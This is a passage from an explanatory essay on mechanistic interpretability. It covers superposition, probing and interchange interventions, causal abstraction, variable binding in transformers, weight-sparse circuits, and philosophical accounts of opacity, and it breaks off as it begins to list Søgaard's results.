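# Conceptual tools for reverse-engineering the computation of neural networks

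## What a neural network computes, and what reverse-engineering it means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear steps, and an automatic training procedure, not a designer, sets the numbers in it. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of those numbers, along with every intermediate result for a given input. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out that this data is not an explanation and is of little help in predicting the response to a new prompt. Researchers in the field try to turn the numbers into an account that a person can follow, much as a programmer might recover source code from a compiled program. They have borrowed concepts from software, harmonic analysis, geometry, statistical physics, learning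 theory, cognitive science and probability. The choice of concepts depends partly on whether networks are hard to understand because they have too many parts or because nobody yet has the right concepts for what the parts do.

### Weights, activations and the ReLU

A network's weights are numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. A single neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products (often with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(z,0)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer is a group of neurons that process the same inputs in parallel. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer computes for one input to the network.

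Take a network with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, one layer of two neurons, and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad y=h_1+h_2$$

The network has six weights: 1 and −1 into the first neuron, −1 and 1 into the second, and 1 and 1 into the output. For $a=3$ and $b=5$, the two sums are −2 and 2, the ReLU turns them into 0 and 2, and the output is 2. For $a=9$ and $b=5$, the activation is (4, 0) and the output is 4. The network computes the distance between its two inputs, $|a-b|$. Without the ReLU, the two sums would always cancel and the output would be zero. More generally, a stack of linear layers with no nonlinear step between them is equivalent to a single linear map, so adding layers would not let the network compute anything new.

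The pair $(h_1,h_2)$ is a point in a plane. A layer with a thousand neurons gives a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and most of the ideas below are about how such points are arranged.

In this example, a person who already knew the answer chose the weights. Training instead starts from random weights, measures the error on an example and adjusts every weight to make the correct answer slightly more likely. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of text, and training repeats this task trillions of times without rewarding tidy solutions.

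### Networks that read text

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a running activation $s$, its hidden state, from each step to the next:

$$s_t=\mathrm{ReLU}(W s_{t-1}+U x_t)$$

The weight matrices $W$ and $U$ are the same at every step, so the network can retain information about earlier items only in $s$.

The transformer, the architecture behind current large language models, processes all positions of its input in parallel, which makes training much faster (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). The network first looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the formulation of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the embedding starts a running sum at that token's position, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream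 through a linear map, computes something, and adds its result back in. The stream itself does no processing. Information added by one layer stays there for all later layers unless a later component adds the negative of it.

Two sorts of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions. At position $i$ it computes a query vector, compares it by dot product with a key vector from each position $j$ up to $i$, and converts the results into proportions $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. It then adds to the stream at $i$ the quantity

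$$\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. Where a head reads from and what it copies are therefore separable questions. The other component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, moves nothing. It is a layer of neurons like those in the example above, and it works on each position by itself. After the last layer a final matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising step turns the scores into probabilities.

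Since each component only adds to the residual stream, the final scores split into a sum with one term per component. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write out this sum in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Each term measures only a component's direct effect on the output, and leaves out its effect through later layers that read from it, which can be far larger.

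Neuron outputs also have to share the stream's dimensions. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so Elhage and colleagues calculate that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has dimensions.

### Features, circuits and superposition

In *Zoom In*, an essay on image classifiers, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed features and circuits as units for describing a network. A feature is a unit in a decomposition of activations, usually a direction in activation space that stands for one property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. For instance, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 detects cars using positive weights for wheels in the lower part of its input region and for car windows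 in the upper part.

It would be convenient if every neuron were a feature, and there is an argument for expecting it. In a purely linear layer one could rotate all the activations and undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and the output would not change, so no single coordinate would have any special status. The ReLU acts on each neuron separately and breaks this symmetry. That, Ferrando and colleagues note, makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own. (The residual stream has no such nonlinearity, and its coordinates have no special status.)

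Many neurons nonetheless respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make circuits very hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. Some of this mixing arises when the network spreads a feature over neurons that mostly detect something else. In the layer after the car detector, for example, it spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

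The usual explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than a layer has dimensions, in overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed it in a network small enough to analyse. The network squeezes a list $x$ of $n$ feature values into $m$ dimensions and tries to recover it:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h+b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that stands for feature $i$. With three equally important and equally rare features and two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions 120 degrees apart:

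$$W_1=(1,\,0),\qquad W_2=(-0.5,\,0.87),\qquad W_3=(-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

Suppose only the first feature is present, with value 1, and the bias is zero. Then $h=(1,0)$. Projecting $h$ onto the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers (1, 0, 0) exactly. If the first two features are both present with value 1, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the network outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0), which is half the correct value for each feature. If all three are present with value 1, the directions cancel and the network outputs (0, 0, 0).

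Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often features collide. If each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, exactly one is present on 13.5% of inputs and two or more on only 0.7%. For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss (the error that training reduces) behaves like

$$L\sim\sum_i I_i\left(1-\|W_i\|^2\right)^2+\sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The first term shrinks as the network represents more features. The second penalises any overlap between directions, and in the linear network it always cancels the gain from an extra feature. The ReLU changes this balance, because a negative overlap, like the −0.5 in the triangle, costs nothing as long as one feature is present at a time. Training bears the analysis out. Given five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the network keeps only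 the two most important when features are usually present. When each feature is absent 80% of the time it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five as a pentagon.

Polysemantic neurons arise because there are more features than coordinates. The first coordinate of $h$ is 1 for the first feature and −0.5 for each of the other two, while the second is 0, 0.87 and −0.87 for the three features. Three directions cannot all lie along two axes, however the triangle is rotated, so at least one coordinate must respond to several features. Those features may be unrelated. The toy network tends to overlap features that never occur together, which fits the example of car features stored in dog neurons.

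It is less certain how far this carries over to large networks, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise. Theorists are still working out the toy case. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the version in which all features are equally important, and distinguishes a regime where the represented features fit without overlap from one where they overlap and the network still leaves other features out.

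### Probing, intervening and decomposing

Researchers have three basic operations for finding out what an activation contains. One is to fit a probe, a simple and often linear model that predicts some property of the input from the activations. If the probe succeeds on fresh data, the activations contain that information in an accessible form, but this does not show that the network uses it. In the two-neuron network, for example, the readout $h_1-h_2$ recovers $a-b$ perfectly, including its sign, but the output $h_1+h_2$ does not depend on the sign. Probing also requires labelled examples of a property that someone has already thought of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses.

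An intervention changes an internal quantity while the network runs. For $a=3$ and $b=5$, changing the activation from (0, 2) to (2, 0) reverses the sign the probe reads but leaves the output at 2, which shows that the output does not depend on the sign. In a language model, we can record activations on the prompt "the capital of Italy is" and insert them during a run on "the capital of France is". The places where this changes "Paris" to "Rome" carry whatever distinguishes the two prompts, but may not carry what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

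Causal evidence can also mislead. Setting both neurons of the small network to 2 gives an output of 4, but no input produces that pair of activations, so the result doesn't show how the network normally operates. In large networks, when researchers switch off one component, others sometimes change their behaviour and take over its function, which Quanta Magazine describes as self-repair. A small effect therefore doesn't prove that the component was unused.

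Neither operation supplies a list of the features in a layer, and that is what sparse dictionaries are for. The most common kind, the sparse autoencoder, is a small two-layer network that translates an activation $v$ into a much longer list $f$, nearly all zeros, and then rebuilds the activation as a sum of directions $d_k$:

$$v\approx\sum_k f_k\,d_k$$

Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activation and the number or size of the nonzero entries. In the triangle example, most points lie along three rays in the plane because the features are rare, and a dictionary of three directions can recover all three. Older methods such as principal component analysis can return at most two directions in a plane.

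A dictionary can provide candidate features that no one named beforehand, but it will produce some decomposition whether or not the network computes with those features. Sharkey and colleagues list a good deal of evidence for caution. In a 2024 experiment, replacing GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries reduced its text prediction to about the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The entries also depend on the dictionary's training data. Dictionaries trained on chats had good entries for refusing harmful requests, which dictionaries trained on general text lacked. Even a perfect dictionary would describe only the activations, not how the weights turn one activation into the next.

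### What counts as reverse-engineering

A description reverse-engineers a network, or part of one, when it is shorter than the weights, correct beyond the inputs it was tested on, and usable for prediction. "The distance between $a$ and $b$" meets these criteria for the two-neuron network because it replaces six weights and gives the right output for every pair of numbers. A table of recorded inputs and outputs does not, because it grows with every case and can't predict the output for an input it doesn't contain. Sharkey and colleagues similarly say that understanding a network means knowing enough about its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it.

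Their review divides reverse-engineering into three steps. Researchers decompose the network into parts, describe what each part does and how the parts interact, and validate the description by testing its predictions. If a test fails, they revise the description or the decomposition. To validate a description, they can predict the effect of an intervention, construct an input on which the network should fail, or replace part of the network with handmade weights. The review criticizes the field for often treating plausible descriptions as conclusions without such tests.

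Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, carried out all three steps for a few small tasks. They made decomposition easier by forcing most weights to zero during training, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so that each neuron has few connections. One task was to close a string in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In an early layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the prediction. Across their tasks, performance stayed intact when everything outside each circuit was held at its average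 value, but dropped severely when only the circuit was held at its average.

A second circuit allowed a stricter test. The model closes a list with one bracket or two depending on whether the average of an "open bracket" signal over all preceding tokens exceeds a threshold. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, which implies that the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. The model does make these mistakes, and so do ordinary dense models of similar ability.

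Gao and colleagues interpreted circuits by hand, and each circuit took a researcher about a day. The models were small and very inefficient to train. Scaling the method past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability remains an open problem. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually. This was not true of Pythia-70m, a small language model with ordinary dense weights.

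## Reading a network as a program: variables and bindings

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, works out the comparison between a trained network and a compiled program term by term:

| Compiled software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Program binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Program state, or memory | Activations |
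| Variable, or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A binary is a list of instructions for changing the contents of memory, and a weight is similarly an instruction for how one activation affects a later one. A reader can't interpret a weight of 0.7 between two neurons without knowing what the neurons respond to, just as they can't interpret the statement `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for. People who reverse-engineer software generally don't have the variable names, so they have to work out what each variable represents. They also have to work out where one variable stops and the next begins, since memory is one long row of bits.

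Olah's main argument concerns the curse of dimensionality, which means that the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. A picture of only 100 black or white pixels has $2^{100}$ versions, about $10^{30}$, so nobody could understand a network by going through its inputs one at a time. Considering only realistic inputs doesn't help much, because they also vary in many ways. In a photograph, any object could enter from any side. Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by explaining only what happens near a single input. Programmers avoid it without these restrictions by reading code, which describes what a program does on every input and doesn't get longer as the number of inputs grows. A network's weights are also a finite description of this sort.

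Reading that description requires understanding the activations, which are also high-dimensional. A 100-bit memory has as many possible states as the picture has versions. But if each bit is a separate variable, a reader can work out any state after learning only 100 meanings. Olah concludes that mechanistic interpretability is possible only if activations can be broken into independently understandable pieces. He considers this more important than modularity, the division of a program into self-contained parts. A program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables would be far harder to read than even one written as a single giant function.

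The argument establishes a requirement but doesn't show whether trained networks meet it. It also assumes the reader already knows to look for variables and operations on them.

### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Olah's essay includes no test of whether a proposed variable is present in a network. Causal abstraction provides such a test. It is a theory of when one causal system is a simplified version of another. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses it to define what it means for a system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement an algorithm.

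They treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, with a rule for each one that computes its value from the values of others. In the network, the variables are the outputs of individual neurons. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network $L$ into states of the algorithm $H$, and a second map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention $i$ that the maps cover,

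$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i))=\mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

where $L_i$ is the network after the intervention. The result has to be the same whether one intervenes on the network and translates the outcome, or translates the intervention and runs the algorithm.

The earlier swap between the Italy and France prompts was an interchange intervention: it gives an internal variable the value it would have had on a different input. Take an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps:

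$$S=x+y,\qquad \text{output}=S+z$$

On the base input (1, 2, 3), $S$ is 3 and the output is 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), $S$ is 9 and the output is 15. If we run the algorithm on the base input but give $S$ its value from the source, the output is 9 + 3 = 12. If a network implements this algorithm, some part of it must play the role of $S$, and copying that part's value from the source run into the base run must also give 12.

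The following network, which has no ReLU to keep the arithmetic short, does implement it, but not in an obvious way:

$$g_1=x+y+2z,\qquad g_2=2x+2y-z,\qquad \text{output}=0.6\,g_1+0.2\,g_2$$

It outputs $x+y+z$ for every input. Its activation is (9, 3) on the base input and (21, 12) on the source. Copying over the first neuron gives 13.2 and copying over the second gives 7.8, so neither neuron is $S$. But $S$ is present as a direction. The quantities

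$$\frac{g_1+2g_2}{5}=x+y,\qquad \frac{2g_1-g_2}{5}=z$$

are perpendicular coordinates for the same plane, turned at an angle to the neurons. In these coordinates the base is (3, 3) and the source is (9, 6). Replacing the first coordinate gives (9, 3), which corresponds to a value of 15 for both neurons and an output of 12.

A change of coordinates like this is called an alignment map. Geiger and colleagues count a network as implementing an algorithm if a permitted alignment map makes each of the algorithm's variables correspond to its own group of coordinates. Their definition does not specify which maps to permit.

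A single pair of inputs proves little. Suppose that a network's two neurons compute $x$ and $y+z$, and the output adds them. This network never computes $x+y$. Yet copying its second neuron from the source gives 1 + 11 = 12, which is right by coincidence. With (4, 5, 7) as the source it gives 13, while the algorithm still gives 12. Researchers therefore use many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the fraction of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap:

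$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{network}_{S\leftarrow s_n}(b_n)=\mathrm{algorithm}_{S\leftarrow s_n}(b_n)\,\big]$$

Here $b_n$ and $s_n$ are the base and source inputs of pair $n$, the arrow means that $S$ takes its value from the source, and the bracket equals 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise. Researchers usually find the map with distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation by gradient descent until swaps in the rotated coordinates produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. They then measure the accuracy on held-out pairs.

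Geiger and colleagues describe a trained network for which the rotation mattered. The network takes two pairs of objects and outputs whether both pairs show the same relation, either sameness or difference. Some theorists had argued that such tasks require a symbolic architecture. The obvious algorithm uses one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for whether the second does, then compares them. In a 2024 experiment, directions in a hidden layer behaved like these two variables, but no groups of neurons did.

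### Binding a name to a value

A program also has to find a variable's current value from its name. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer from scratch to do this. Each of their 500,000 programs had 17 lines. The first 16 lines each assigned a digit or another variable to a letter, and the last was a query for the value of one letter. For example, given `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, the value of `w` is 2, and finding it takes three steps. The queried letter was up to four steps from its digit, and the remaining assignments were distractors.

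The model, which had 12 layers and 37.8 million weights, went through three phases in training. In the first 800 steps it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56%, largely because it gave the number from the first or second line of the program. This shortcut worked because Wu and colleagues had deliberately generated many long chains, and long chains tend to start near the top. In the last phase, which they date from step 34,000, accuracy climbed to 99% and eventually exceeded 99.9% on new programs.

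To trace the mechanism, the researchers ran interchange interventions in which the source program differed from the base program only in the digit at the start of the chain. If copying the residual stream from the source run at a certain layer and token made the model answer with the new digit, that location carried the value. In most programs, particular attention heads moved the value along the chain, from the digit to the right-hand side of the next assignment and eventually to the query. One head took part in both the second and third moves, which suggests that the model used a similar format at each step instead of a separate mechanism for each.

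Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as addressable memory, a store in which a program can look up a value by its address. Their most direct evidence comes from the right-hand token of each assignment, where they found two small sets of directions, 10 that encode the number and 26 that encode the name of the variable on the left. Swapping only the number directions between programs had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. A single token position therefore holds both a name and a value, in parts of the activation that researchers can change separately.

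The network's procedure is less tidy than the program this description suggests. The shortcut for the first line survived to the end of training, and the general mechanism overrides it only when the shortcut would give the wrong answer. In four-step programs, the interventions traced the value only partway along the chain. The model solves these programs almost perfectly, but the analysis recovers only part of its method.

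Language models trained on ordinary text also bind values to names. In a 2024 study that Wu and colleagues summarise, Feng and Steinhardt found that such models attach a vector, called a binding ID, to an entity and its attribute. In a sentence about a red cup and a blue plate, "cup" and "red" would get one ID, and "plate" and "blue" another. Every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families had this mechanism, and the IDs still worked after the researchers transplanted them from one task to another. This is some evidence that binding isn't just a product of training on toy programs.

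### Axioms for a complete explanation

An interchange intervention tests particular variables, whereas an explanation of a whole network has to be right at every step. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, take a standard from abstract interpretation, a branch of program analysis that approximates what a program does in order to make the analysis feasible. They split the network and the proposed explanation into the same number of steps. An abstraction function turns the activations after each step into the explanation's symbols, and a concretisation function turns symbols back into activations. Four axioms each have to hold on at least a proportion $1-\epsilon$ of inputs:

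- Component equivalence: given the symbols read from the network before a step, the explanation produces the symbols that the network reaches after it.
- Prefix equivalence: the explanation, run by itself from the start to any step, arrives at the same symbols as the network.
- Component replaceability: replacing one step of the network with the matching step of the explanation leaves the final output unchanged.
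- Prefix replaceability: replacing all the network's steps up to some point leaves the final output unchanged.

The prefix axioms exist because errors can accumulate. An explanation with ten steps, each wrong on 1% of inputs, can be wrong on up to 10% of inputs. One influential analysis studied a small network that computes with waves instead of discrete steps. Palumbo and colleagues point out that this analysis gave evidence about individual components but not about prefixes.

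They applied the axioms to a small two-layer transformer that solves 2-SAT problems. A 2-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of two conditions to hold, and the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. For example, "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" are both satisfied if $x_1$ is true. The problems had ten clauses and up to five variables, and the model was right on 99.76% of the test set.

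The first layer parses the formula. The position of each clause's second condition attends mainly to that clause's two conditions, so it comes to hold the whole clause. The second layer then evaluates the formula by going through possible assignments of the five variables, of which there are only 32. Attention patterns were not enough to reveal this, so Palumbo and colleagues used automatically learned decision trees to describe the layer. They report evidence that the resulting explanation satisfies the axioms.

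The recovered algorithm is recognisably a program, but a computer scientist would probably write a different one, because the number of assignments doubles with every added variable and much faster algorithms for 2-SAT exist. The axioms cover only the explanation's accuracy, so whether a person can understand it remains a matter of judgement.

### Are the variables in the network?

Philosophers, notably Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, used to object that a network with distributed representations lacks the machinery of symbolic programs, such as variables and slots that different values can fill. Steele's opinion essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* (2026) replies that when interpretability succeeds, it disproportionately finds slots and pointers. In Steele's experiment, a model reads that Anna believes the cup is blue when it is really red. According to Steele, the model stores the cup's colour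 in a slot without marking whose view it is, and a few directions at the question determine whether the answer follows Anna's belief or reality. In several model families, changing those directions switches the answer without altering the stored colour.

However, the successes are a biased sample. Researchers look for variables with methods designed to find them, and often choose tasks that a programmer would solve with variables. If they find no such structure, they are more likely to conclude that the analysis failed than that the network works some other way.

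Polysemantic neurons are a more immediate obstacle to dividing a network into variables. Software is fairly easy to divide partly because processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related bits together. Olah compares this to how the ReLU encourages features to align with individual neurons, but in networks the effect is often too weak to prevent polysemanticity. Alignment maps avoid the problem by using directions instead of neurons, but the result depends on how flexible the map is.

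Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it solves. They assume that the possible inputs are countable, as texts are, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order. The proof depends most on two further assumptions, that different inputs lead to different activations at every layer and that every output is reachable from some activation at every layer.

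The addition example shows why the result follows. Suppose that a network adds three whole numbers correctly by some unknown method. Since every input leaves a different activation, the activation reveals which three numbers went in. A complicated enough map can therefore identify the input, work out $x+y$, and put the result in one coordinate and everything else in the others. To swap in $S$ from (4, 5, 6), it combines $S=9$ with the remaining coordinates from (1, 2, 3). It then has to turn this combination back into an activation, and it can use any spare one from which the network outputs 12. The swap works every time, even if the network never computes $x+y$, because the map does that addition itself. (The network with neurons $x$ and $y+z$ is an exception, since (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) give it the same activation.)

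This only proves that a suitable map exists, so Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to train one. In their main test on language models, a sentence names two people, one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The algorithm's only internal variable records the order in which the names occur. With a nonlinear map, the interchange-intervention accuracy was perfect for untrained Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 to 410 million weights. These models had not yet learned the task, and the two smallest sizes never do, so a perfect score can evidently depend more on the map than on the network.

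The map can be restricted to linear functions or rotations. In the same experiment, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own ability during training. The restriction is based on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. They also cite small recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly, with a symbol's position encoded in the order of magnitude of a vector. A researcher who uses only linear maps can therefore miss variables, but an unrestricted map can make it look as if the network has variables that it lacks.

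Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers debated the same trade-off for probes, because a complex probe can memorise the answers, and they proposed several complexity penalties without settling on one. A stricter test of generalisation looks more promising. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training. A map that had found a variable the network uses should have worked on new names too.

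Linear maps can also give misleading results. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a network in which one direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two directions into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the network had a rule that women take plural verbs. When they trained such a map on the language model Pythia-1b, the swaps had a strong effect.

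The problem with the made-up grammar rule also arose with a variable that researchers had seriously proposed. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. One plausible algorithm for this uses a variable that records whether to carry a one. Since 18 + 11 has no carry, swapping its value for this variable into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations fail to locate such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map finds a plane in which the swap works. Within that plane, the direction that distinguished carries from non-carries was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer by ten. Removing the plane from the activations lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, which is strong evidence that the model doesn't rely on it for addition, although self-repair could hide some dependence. For ordinary agreement between a verb and a plural subject,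 the two corresponding directions were not perpendicular, and normal inputs already lay in the regions that produced the right verb. Interchange accuracy is therefore necessary evidence for a variable, but checks like these are needed too.

### Training networks to fit the vocabulary

Researchers can train a network in which variables should be easier to find, rather than search for them in an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues did this with weight-sparse transformers, the source of the quotation-mark circuit described earlier. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents the project as a bet that sparse networks will be simpler to understand. After every training step, the procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix, and it gradually keeps fewer. Because each neuron has few connections, the model is less able to spread one concept over many channels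 of the residual stream. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

One of these circuits binds a variable to its type. After the line `current = set()`, the model needs the type of `current` to predict that `.add` can follow the name and `+=` cannot. An attention head first copies the name `current` to the position of `set()`. When the name appears again, another head uses the copy to find that position and copies the type to where the model needs it. The name and the value end up together at one token position, as in the model that Wu and colleagues trained. This account is only partial, because Gao and colleagues call their diagram of the circuit a rough schematic, and the channels in it have 100 connections to the rest of the network.

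Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its predictions and its interpretability. But the circuits for harder tasks still spread some concepts over several neurons that also have other functions. The size of some features carries information, as well as whether they are on or off, so a complete explanation has to account for their exact values.

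We also don't know whether ordinary networks contain the same circuits. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each layer. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second edit, to a signal for lines of code that should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Like an alignment map, a bridge is trained, so it needs the same scrutiny. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

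## Opacity from complexity and opacity from missing concepts

Opacity from complexity is failure to understand a system, such as a neural network, because it has more parts than anyone can get through, even though the concepts for describing those parts are available. Conceptual opacity is failure to understand a system because the concepts that would give a short, correct description of it are missing, so examining more parts won't help. "Conceptual opacity" is a working label, since philosophers who write about the opacity of machine learning mostly divide it along other lines.

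We can tell the two kinds of opacity apart by asking whether more time and labour would produce understanding without new concepts. They would for the compiled binary of an operating system. No one person could read all of its instructions, but programmers know what files, processes and memory addresses are, and a large enough team could work through the binary function by function. A trained network with 432 parameters that nobody has yet explained fails the test. Its weights fit on a page, so the number of parts can't be the obstacle. Labour here means reading, tracing and tabulating. If it included inventing new concepts, every system that people could ever understand would pass the test.

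An even smaller system shows what a missing concept looks like. The logistic map is a rule that biologists use, with various numbers in place of the 4, to model how the size of one generation determines the size of the next:

$$x_{n+1}=4x_n(1-x_n)$$

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, use it to illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions. Starting from 0.51, the rule gives 0.530 after ten steps. Starting from 0.52, it gives 0.996. Someone who knows only arithmetic can calculate as many steps as they like without seeing why the results differ so much. Someone who knows trigonometry can write $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$, and then

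$$4\sin^2\theta\,(1-\sin^2\theta)=(2\sin\theta\cos\theta)^2=\sin^2(2\theta)$$

Each step doubles an angle, so $x_n=\sin^2(2^n\theta_0)$, where $\theta_0$ is the starting angle. The two starting points correspond to angles of 45.573 and 46.146 degrees. Ten doublings multiply the 0.573-degree gap between them by 1,024, to more than a full turn. We would not have found the concept of an angle by calculating more steps.

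Nobody can run the test on a large language model because it would take unlimited labour. Researchers who have so far failed to explain a large network may have lacked either time or a concept. Small networks give clearer evidence because a researcher can come close to exhausting the ordinary methods on them.

Real cases usually involve both kinds of opacity. Before researchers had the concept of superposition, testing a polysemantic neuron on more images would only have lengthened the list of things it responded to. Sparse dictionaries then offered a way to separate the neuron's meanings, but the complexity remained. The dictionary of GPT-4's activations mentioned earlier has 16 million entries, and at a minute per entry, one person working full time would need about 150 years to look at them all. Even then, the result would be incomplete because the dictionary loses information.

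### How philosophers have divided opacity

The usual starting point is the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, written for computer simulations, that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements. This fits opacity from complexity well because, as Stein and Raidl explain, people are finite reasoners and can't know every relevant step of a long computation. It fits conceptual opacity less well. Someone who has written out ten steps of the logistic map knows every element of the calculation, yet may not know about the angle. One could count the angle as a relevant element, but then the definition depends entirely on what "relevant" means, which Stein and Raidl say authors often leave vague.

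Boge distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned, and Stein and Raidl take this distinction as one of their starting points. How-opacity concerns the way training changes the network's function in response to data, while what-opacity concerns the patterns in the data that the network's success depends on. Boge illustrates what-opacity with an example from particle physics. In 2014, Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out simulated collisions of a certain type. Physicists normally calculate informative quantities for such a classifier, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before reaching the detector. The deep networks performed only modestly better with these quantities than with the more basic measurements alone, which suggested that they had learned equivalent quantities from those measurements.

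Researchers can study what a network has learned without looking at its weights. In 2018, Chang and colleagues did this for networks that detect a hypothetical particle, by removing information about a chosen quantity from the data and measuring how much performance dropped. For one version of the particle, removing information about its mass was enough to reduce the network to guessing. For another, they also had to remove information about a quantity related to the angles of the outgoing particles.

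What-opacity comes closest to conceptual opacity when a network trained without labels finds a pattern in a field that has no theory for it yet, which is the case that concerns Boge most. Scientists would then have to form a concept before they could say what the network had found. In the two physics studies, however, the researchers already had the concept of mass and only had to find out whether the network relied on it. Another difference is that what-opacity is about patterns in the world, whereas mechanistic interpretability is about the network's own computation. Knowing that a network uses a particle's mass doesn't tell us how its weights calculate it.

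Søgaard draws a different line. A network is inference-opaque if experts, on inspecting it, can't say why in general it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque if they can't say how the training data led to its parameters. Søgaard then asks which properties of neural networks are enough to cause each kind. The method is to take a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree (a flowchart of if-else questions), add one property, and see whether the model becomes opaque. The results are as follows:

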